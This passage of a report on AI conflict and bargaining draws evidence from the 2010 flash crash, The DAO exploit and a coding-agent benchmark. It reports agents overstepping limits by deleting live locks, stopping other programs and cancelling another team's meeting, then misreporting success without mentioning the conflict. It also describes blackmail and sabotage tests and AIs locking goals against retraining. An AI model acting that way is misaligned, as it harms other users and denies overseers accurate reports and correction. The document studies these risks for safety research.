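In these experiments, belief in a threat and compliance with it did not always go together. Automation made the second public sample believe the threat more without clearly making them more willing to comply. It made the Members of Parliament more willing to comply without clearly making them believe the threat more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. In Payne's tournament, opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's conditional threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's, although Payne argues that they took Claude's more seriously.

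These experiments do not establish whether a crisis would end without serious destruction. Only the tournament followed a dispute between different models to its end, and its rules rewarded escalation. The survey asked people what they would do but did not follow the crisis any further.

Automating a threat can make disaster more likely even if more targets give in. Suppose, for illustration, that targets give in to a human-controlled threat 40% of the time and that the leader carries it out after one refusal in five. The chance of disaster is then 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. If an automated system carries out the threat after every refusal and targets give in 80% of the time, the chance is 0.2 × 1 = 20%, before counting accidents. Compliance would have to exceed 88% for automation to make disaster less likely. If it rose by only 9 percentage points to 49%, matching the change in support among the Members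 of Parliament, the chance of disaster would be 51%.

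## Evidence from trading systems, smart contracts and coding agents

In their survey, Schwartz and Horowitz asked people to imagine a machine that would act before anyone could stop it. Simpler software already trades shares and holds money without waiting for a person's approval, and some of its failures left detailed records. These records help check the theory's claims that speed leaves people little time to correct a mistake and that code can bind the people who use it.

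### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) completed the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September.

The fall began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Prices were already volatile and buyers scarce when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavy trading therefore made it sell faster, even if much of that trading was others reselling contracts they had just bought from it.

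| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts while the futures price falls rapidly |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for the futures are below 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
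| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the futures price steadies and begins to recover |
| 3:08 | The futures are nearly back at their earlier price, and most shares trade normally |

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* how the pause worked. Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. The exchange's software stopped trading if a chain of these orders was about to move the E-mini by more than 6 points, roughly half a percent. For five seconds traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The market then reopened with an auction, as it did every morning.

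Five seconds is too short for people to confer, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting buy orders build up before the next trade. It also stopped every trader in that market at once, so waiting didn't put anyone at a disadvantage. But it covered only the futures, and some individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover.

The crash did not require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues studied every regular E-mini trade during the main trading hours that day and on the three days before. The fastest traders bought and sold in the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. They and the slower middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Hammond and colleagues cite the study when they warn that errors that may be acceptable in isolation can compound in a network of agents. The official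 account drew on an early version of the study, so the study doesn't independently confirm it, and analysts still disagree about how the fund's program placed its orders. An article on an LSE blog compares the crash with the "Flash Rally" of October 2014 in the market for American government debt.

The crash is good evidence that simple programs can cause large losses before people organise a response. People had time to notice the fall during those thirteen minutes, but thousands of separate traders did not have time to work out its cause and agree on what to do. The crash is poor evidence about conflict, because nobody was bargaining. The fund made no demands or threats, and much of what some investors lost by selling at low prices went to the buyers. Fast negotiating systems might do better or worse than these programs, which could not propose that everyone stop.

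### How a smart contract binds its users

Exchanges cancelled some of the trades made at extreme prices that day. A smart contract is meant to prevent such corrections. It is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out as its code directs. Many computers run the code and record the same result, so no single operator can block a payment or alter the terms.

A smart contract could replace the researchers' guarantee of payment in *CoopEval*. If a lone defector owed the cooperator 2 points, each player could deposit 2 points beforehand. The program would return both deposits if the players made the same choice, and would give both to the cooperator if only one defected. The promise to pay is credible because the program already holds the deposits. Neither player has to understand how the other thinks, as long as both can read the program.

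The program also has to detect who defected, which is easy if the players' moves are transactions on the blockchain. If the agreement concerns a delivery of goods or the position of an army, someone has to report what happened, and the players must trust that person instead of each other.

### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Its members bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and could leave by splitting off into a "child" fund. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used the split function to drain the fund. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) reported in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker called the function again from inside the first call, collecting ether many times in a single transaction.

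In simplified form, a program with this weakness pays a departing member in three steps:

1. Check how much the member is owed.
2. Send that amount.
3. Record that the member has been paid.

If the member's account is itself a program, receiving the money starts that program, which can request another payment before the fund records the one it just sent. A member who is owed 10 and collects five payments this way receives 50. Recording each payment before sending it would prevent this. The network ran the fund's code exactly as its programmers had written it, so the attacker did not have to break into anything.

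The ether went into a child fund, and the code kept the attacker from withdrawing it for about 27 days. Buterin announced a proposal to freeze the money before then. Under new software, the network would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child funds.

Ethereum's users eventually chose a remedy that went further. Jeffrey Wilcke (2016) set out the plan in *To fork or not to fork*, on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development. At block 1,920,000 of the ledger, new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a recovery contract, where members could exchange every 100 tokens for 1 ether. Wilcke wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork, and that an online community vote would set the default in the Foundation's software.

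The change took effect on 20 July. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners, the operators of the computers that add new blocks to the ledger, had adopted the new software. The software left the attacker's transactions in place but added a transfer that the old rules would have forbidden, and the miners did not need the attacker's consent to run it.

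The remaining users kept running the old software, which left two ledgers with a shared past. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned it on both. The Foundation backed the changed ledger. Supporters of the old ledger, where the change never happened, renamed it Ethereum Classic.

Ethereum Classic's supporters published a declaration of independence whose principles include "Code is law". They conceded that rescuing the fund's members had felt right at first, but they called the vote unrepresentative. They also argued that if a majority can alter one valid transaction because it disapproves of the result, every other transaction is open to question, and that people around the world disagree about what is right. This argument is strong when applied to commitments, because a community that can cancel the effects of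 a mistake can also cancel a promise that someone has relied on.

### Errors in binding code

An automated commitment executes its code as written, including any mistakes. A judge could have asked what The DAO's members meant the split function to do, but the network could only run it. The DAO was not a rare exception. *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (Buterin, 2016), published two days after the attack, lists contract failures that Ethereum's users had helped to collect. In some contracts, the programmers had mixed up names. Others, including a rock-paper-scissors game in which players could cheat, exposed data that should have stayed secret. A cryptographic commitment scheme could have prevented the cheating, but not The DAO's payment error.

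On the day of the attack, Buterin advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into one contract until they had more experience or better tools. He made an exception for systems that the community could easily correct by changing the ledger.

The DAO's members could recover their ether because it still existed and could be reassigned on the ledger. If an AI system carried out a military threat by mistake, changing its software could not undo the damage.

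### Who can change the system beneath

The attacker could rely on the fund's code but not on the ledger that recorded the result. A smart contract can therefore bind its users, but a large enough majority of the people who run the network can still override it. This is a version of the undoing problem in which outsiders, not the agent that made the commitment, can undo it.

Using that power took nearly five weeks and the cooperation of most miners. It also depended on a waiting period that kept the attacker from withdrawing the money at once. Few disputes over a small contract would move so many people to act, so the code may be practically irrevocable for two ordinary traders. Outsiders have more reason to intervene when a commitment would do great harm, provided they have time.

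The target of a threat locked into a smart contract may refuse to give in because it expects the network to intervene. If the target is wrong, the code carries out the threat. An AI agent's commitment similarly depends on everyone who controls the computers, chips and software the agent runs on.

### Coding agents that find a resource occupied

Coding agents often have this kind of power over other programs on the same computer. They can stop a program, overwrite its files or delete the marker that reserves a file for it. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents use this power when another program already holds something they need.

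The test, published in September 2026, has 268 cases. In each, a program is already doing useful work when a user asks the agent for something that requires the same resource. The resources include memory, network ports and database connections, and 20 cases involve everyday matters such as calendars and meeting rooms. The researchers checked that the agent's task would succeed if the resource were free, that the other program blocked or slowed it, and that the task worked again once that program released the resource. The agent could run commands without approval, but nobody told it who owned the other program or whether the agent was allowed to interfere with it. Xie and colleagues think the agent should look for a way to do both tasks and, if there is none, explain the problem and let the user decide.

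The researchers tested 17 models in 30 combinations with three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and Codex). A run counted as a takeover if the agent finished its task and the other program failed a health check. A separate model read the record of each run to judge whether the agent had interfered deliberately, and its judgments agreed with a human check in 49 of 50 sampled cases.

| What the other program holds | Deliberate interference | Takeover |
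|---|---|---|
| A name or address that only one program can use | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Shared files or settings that an agent can overwrite | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| A lock or reservation | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Part of a fixed supply, such as disk space | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Capacity that slows down when shared, such as processor time | 27.3% | 13.9% |
| All cases | 57.1% | 44.5% |

The two measures can differ because deliberate interference sometimes fails, and an agent can also harm the other program without meaning to. Claude Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code had the lowest rates, deliberately interfering in 31.6% of runs and completing a takeover in 25.2%. Qwen3.8-Max, also running in Claude Code, had the highest, at 70.2% and 61.2%. In one run, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for eight people. It cancelled another team's regular meeting to get the only suitable room, and told the user only that it had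 made the booking and sent the invitations.

Most of this interference came from agents that had recognised the conflict. Under the default instructions, agents explicitly recognised it in 64.7% of runs, and they interfered in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the rest. Recognition may not have encouraged interference, since an agent usually has to identify an obstacle before it can remove it. Even when agents reported the conflict, they left the decision to the user only 19.4% of the time.

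Some agents treated the other program's claim as a leftover they could delete. One found that another process had locked a set of files, wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", and deleted the lock. Programmers often delete locks left behind by crashed programs, so an agent could easily have learned the habit. But this lock was still in use, and it protected its owner only from programs that respected it or couldn't remove it.

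Instructions had a limited effect. When the researchers added a request to avoid affecting existing work, deliberate interference fell to 49.9% and takeovers to 38.2%. Telling agents that they were authorised to stop other programs raised interference by 7.7 percentage points. Neither instruction had much effect on how often agents recognised the conflict. Whatever the instruction, the agent's final message reported success in about a third of the takeovers that followed deliberate interference, without mentioning the conflict or what the agent had done about it. Xie and colleagues label this "deceptive concealment", but an omission alone does not show intent to deceive.

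These results come from tests in which every case contained a conflict by design and every agent had enough power to win it. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and warn against reading its rates as the frequency of real incidents. It shows that present agents often take what they need without asking the user, the only party they could have consulted. The other programs could not make an offer, object or retaliate, so the benchmark does not test bargaining or show how agents would treat another agent that could fight back.

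The scaffolding may also affect what an agent does. Xie and colleagues compared how the same model handled the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode. In 17.9% of these pairs of runs, the model deliberately interfered under one scaffolding but not the other, although the averages for the two scaffoldings were only 1.5 points apart. In one case, the agent in Claude Code refused to stop the other program without permission, while the agent in OpenCode stopped it.

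Chance could produce such differences, because most combinations had only one run per case. An agent that interferes nine times out of ten in a given case will act differently in 18% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) with nothing else changed. The averages for single models are better evidence. Qwen3.7-Flash deliberately interfered in 41.4% of its runs in Claude Code and 68.6% in OpenCode, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. But its takeover rates were nearly the same, at 46.8% and 49.2%, so the other programs were about as safe with OpenCode as with Claude Code.

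## What developers can build, avoid and measure

In tests by Xie and colleagues, asking coding agents not to affect existing work reduced deliberate interference only from 57% to 50%. Developers who want AI systems to handle disputes well will probably have to do more than instruct them to. It is less clear whether developers should start now, because much more capable systems might avoid costly conflict without that help.

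### Would capable systems need help?

A system able to start a war might also be able to prevent one. It could let a rival inspect copies of it, or join the rival in building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Such steps could overcome both private information and the inability to commit. In 2022 Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gave several reasons why this might not be enough. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.)

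Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design a successor, examine a rival's workings or foresee their own future disputes. Until then, they may be little better than people at solving the problems that lead to conflict. A system may also put off making itself readable if the work would take, say, a year and a rival would use that time to gain power. And some facts may be too complicated to prove. For example, the only way to learn how willing a vast network of AIs is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it.

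Better proof would not prevent incompatible commitments either, because agents must sometimes choose a demand before they know the other side's. Clifton suggests that they could prepare for a clash with layers of conditional commitments. If their demands are incompatible, they bargain again over how to resolve the clash, and if that fails too, they move to the next layer.

An AI that tries to do what its owner wants would normally ask before starting a fight. But there may be no time to ask, or nobody left to answer. The AI may also have made the commitment that leads to the fight months earlier, when that commitment looked harmless.

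### The case for waiting

There are still serious reasons to leave this research to later AI systems. AI assistants may soon do it much faster than people can, and they will know more about what AI bargainers are like. Few people work on AI safety, and those who study bargaining are not working on keeping AI systems under control. Testing current models may also reveal little about later ones.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, concedes part of this. He expects advanced AIs to use SPIs even if nobody encourages it, but he worries that early AIs, or the people in charge of them, will close off the option by mistake. If the chance that AIs use SPIs is already 90%, early work might raise it to 91%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the conflicts would do and what else the researchers could achieve.

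This argument supports a narrower programme than a general study of AI bargaining. Developers can postpone questions that a later assistant could answer equally well, and work now on decisions that take effect before such an assistant exists. These decisions include permanent commitments, training that makes a system spiteful, and rules that prohibit a later remedy. The argument is convincing for cheap precautions, but much weaker for expensive changes to how companies train their models.

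### What each option costs

| Option | How it would help | Main cost | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against spite and needless threats | Both sides prefer more of the possible settlements to fighting | Changes to training | The owner may get worse deals |
| Limits on early irreversible commitments | Fewer demands clash | Missed agreements | Rivals commit first |
| Support for conditional commitments | Each side can cooperate safely | Systems that outsiders can check | Threats become more common |
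| Surrogate goals | Failed threats do less harm | Precise training, and proof for rivals | Threateners demand more or ignore the new goal |
| Measuring capabilities | Less disagreement about who would win | Testing and research | Measurements reveal a coming shift in power |
| Capping capabilities | Smaller shifts in power | Slower progress | Rivals without a cap gain power |

Spite makes conflict more likely because it narrows the bargaining range. In the first example, each side preferred any share above 40 out of 100 to fighting. If each side also counts every point the other fails to get as half a point for itself, it refuses any share below 46.7, and the range shrinks from 20 points to under 7. If each cared about the other's losses as much as its own gains, both would accept only an even split.

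Training can produce spite by accident. Suppose an action takes 1 point from an agent and 3 from its opponent. If the developer keeps whichever agent finishes ahead, the action helps the agent, because it gains 2 points relative to its opponent. Clifton therefore proposes finding and removing training environments that reward spite, which a developer can do without knowing exactly which goals the system is learning. Systems may also pick up conflict-prone habits from human examples, including behaviour that those people would not defend on reflection. Clifton suggests searching for situations that bring out these habits and training against them.

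Removing an AI system's spite can leave its owner worse off. If only one side in the example loses its spite, it will accept as little as 40 while the other still insists on at least 46.7. War becomes less likely, but all the newly acceptable splits favour the spiteful side. Developers would therefore want to remove the wish to harm others while keeping the ability to refuse a bad offer.

Clifton proposes a manual for the people who oversee AI systems, describing which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage, which to discourage, and which to prevent altogether in the early stages. The manual would only need to keep early systems from locking in something disastrous before they or their owners could think further, which would not require solving the theory of bargaining.

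Restricting permanent demands, while permitting commitments that only reduce the harm from a clash, would be better than a general ban on early commitments. In the model of locking in, an agent known to wait gets only 20 when its rival locks in a demand of 80. A ban could also rule out surrogate goals, which DiGiovanni notes may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

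If support for conditional commitments made them perfectly credible, it might end some kinds of conflict, but Clifton warns that a partial improvement in credibility could increase the harm. Suppose that when threats are hard to believe, people make 10, the targets refuse half, and the threateners carry out those 5. If better technology makes threats more believable, people might make 40 and the targets might refuse only a quarter. Each threat is then more likely to succeed, but threateners carry out 10 instead of 5. This is a reason to favour tools that help more with promises than with threats, such as agreements that take effect only if both sides sign.

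### Measuring and capping capabilities

Goldstein's proposals address conflict between AIs and people. To reduce disagreement about who would win, he recommends better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include these systems. In the earlier example, peace was impossible when each side put its own chance of winning at 70%. If good measurements brought both estimates to 50%, the bargaining range would reappear.

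But measurements can also show that one side is about to become much stronger, which led B to attack in the example of shifting power. And an AI that expects its test results to affect a later bargain has a reason to distort them.

Goldstein would therefore limit how fast AI capabilities grow and prevent AI systems from improving other AI systems. In that example, a cap that held A's chance of winning to 65% instead of 80% would make peace possible, but only if B kept enough bargaining power. The cap would have to apply to every serious competitor, because a developer that capped only its own systems would shift power to its rivals.

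Goldstein also suggests building AI systems with many different architectures, so that they would find it harder to act together against people. But these differences would also make it harder for AIs to understand and trust one another, which could increase conflict among them. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published price list, which might pair each human city with a computing cluster that AIs would lose if they attacked the city. Such a list could limit a war by making the consequences clear, but someone would have to be willing to carry out its threats. Trade seems less risky. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they could trade with people and both sides would lose more by fighting.

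### The 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside researchers at a February workshop stressed the need to clarify the theory and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The Center published its agenda in April. DiGiovanni, who leads the work, wants to learn how developers or early AIs might make SPIs impossible later. An AI might be unable to carry out an SPI, for example because its instructions forbid one. Or other agents might have no reason to take part, for example because they expect the AI to demand more once conflict is less damaging.

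The agenda includes tests for language models. One test might involve asking a model to build a successor that permanently demands 60% of a disputed resource. A model with the time and tools to look for a safer arrangement would do badly if it complied without considering that the rival might do the same. Other tests would check whether a model can recognise an SPI, reason correctly about why others would accept one, and distinguish settled questions from disputed ones. DiGiovanni plans to start with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, then to more elaborate simulated environments.

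*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how the author would run the tests and what he would count as a clear failure. He wants to look only for clear mistakes because attempts to change how a model bargains in general could have large unintended effects. He thinks such mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he is unsure how much could be learned from them about future systems.

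DiGiovanni also hopes to turn a collection of possible scenarios into a short checklist for people and AIs to consult before committing themselves. They might check whether a commitment is permanent, whether it forbids every later change of goals, and whether it allows a less harmful outcome if bargaining fails. A checklist would do little about a commitment race, in which each side may know the danger and still feel pressure to hurry. DiGiovanni accepts this and would consider simpler measures, such as adding good material about SPIs to training data.

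The last part of the agenda is preparing for AI systems to do much of the research. In April 2026, DiGiovanni found then-current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. Newer models may already do better, especially at formal proofs that a computer can check. It is harder to check whether an informal argument addresses the right question. The Center is therefore building a benchmark to show which tasks researchers can safely hand over to AI.

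Progress has been slow because the Center on Long-Term Risk, as it reported in its summer update, had very few people for this work. It had posted a brief report on its first tests and was planning a four-week online course for August, partly to find researchers to hire.

### A rule against changing values

DiGiovanni gives an example of a sensible precaution that could prevent an SPI. Suppose a developer worries that its AI might drift from its original goals, so it forbids the AI to change its values without human approval. Later, a war between AIs kills everyone who could give approval. The surviving AI still faces threats against things that people valued. A surrogate goal could redirect those threats towards something harmless, but the AI isn't allowed to adopt one.

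DiGiovanni would let the AI change its values without approval if it was adopting a surrogate goal and could not reach any humans. He thinks this exception to the rule would preserve the option at very little risk.

The risk depends on who decides whether the exception applies. An AI with flawed values might describe any convenient change as a surrogate goal, or cut its own communications so that it cannot reach anyone. In the earlier example, a surrogate goal reduced the target's average loss by 5 per threat. If one misuse of the exception causes a loss of 5,000, the exception is worthwhile only if misuse happens less than once per thousand threats. Nobody can yet estimate that rate, so the exception would at least need a narrow definition and an independent check that humans were out of reach.

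Developers may be able to avoid the exception, because the rule as written lets them approve a surrogate goal in advance, while they can still examine its effects. Early approval also fits the argument that surrogate goals should come before other bargaining commitments. The AI could instead keep its values and adopt a policy of responding to surrogate threats as if they were real. That would comply with the rule, but rivals would have more reason to doubt that the AI would follow the policy, because an AI that doesn't care whether a threatener burns its own money gains by refusing once the threat arrives.

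### Self-binding and human oversight

An AI that can bind or rewrite itself may be better at making peace, but it is also harder to correct. If it locks its goals to make a promise credible, it uses the same ability that another AI might use to resist retraining, and its owner may not be able to tell why it did so. Locking the goals also preserves any mistakes in them.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic gives priority to correction because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This concern applies to bargaining, because a model with a mistaken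 view of its rival could commit itself to a pointless fight.

Putting oversight first gives an AI's rivals less reason to believe its promises, because people can overrule it. But those people can make the commitment themselves. Suppose an owner could gain 15 by breaking an agreement, and deposits 20 with a third party who will give the money to the other side if the owner breaks it. The promise is then credible in ordinary circumstances, and the owner can still stop the AI in an emergency by giving up the 20. This works less well when the gain from cheating is enormous or when no third party is strong enough to hold the deposit, as in a war between great powers.

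The case for oversight is stronger for present systems. They cannot bind themselves convincingly, since whoever holds their files can restore an earlier version, so little is lost by banning self-binding. That could change if AIs became able to prove that an edit would last. By then, rules written for today's models might be hard to revise, so DiGiovanni wants developers to consider the exceptions early.

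### Would trained bargaining habits last?

Most of these proposals rely on training a model in familiar situations and hoping it behaves the same way in a high-stakes dispute unlike any it has seen. The closest evidence comes from work on misconduct by AI agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

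Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test, in which the AI behaved well, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material. However, training so close to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits.

Training carried over better when the researchers used conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. These conversations had less in common with the test than the direct examples did, but they worked as well as the largest set of direct examples with only a twenty-eighth as much text. They also improved the results of a separate audit. The results depended on the quality of the advice. Without a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution,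 the misconduct rate was 19%.

In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that such improvements survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that documents can shape what a model learns afterwards. Two models given identical alignment training adopted different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they were trained on first.

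OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging findings. A model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour.

Developers who want to teach a model to bargain well should therefore probably explain the reasons for good bargaining across many kinds of dispute, and test the model in disputes unlike its training examples. A model trained on standard bargaining tests could pass them all and still make a reckless commitment elsewhere. Even a low failure rate may be too high when mistakes are permanent. A model that makes a disastrous commitment in 1% of cases has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 independent cases.

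Bargaining is also a harder test than these dilemmas, because the other side may search for situations in which the training fails. Later training could weaken good habits too. The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues measured persisted through reinforcement learning, but a company that rewarded its agents for winning negotiations might teach them to show less restraint.

Broad habits, such as pausing before an irreversible step, have a better chance of lasting than precise ones. An agent can pause slightly too often or too rarely and still avoid most mistakes, but if an agent with a surrogate goal gives in just two percentage points too rarely, a well-informed threatener could return to the original threat. The three-step method that Oesterheld and colleagues tested relies less on training, but the model must still recognise the threat, including in forms that its developers never tested.
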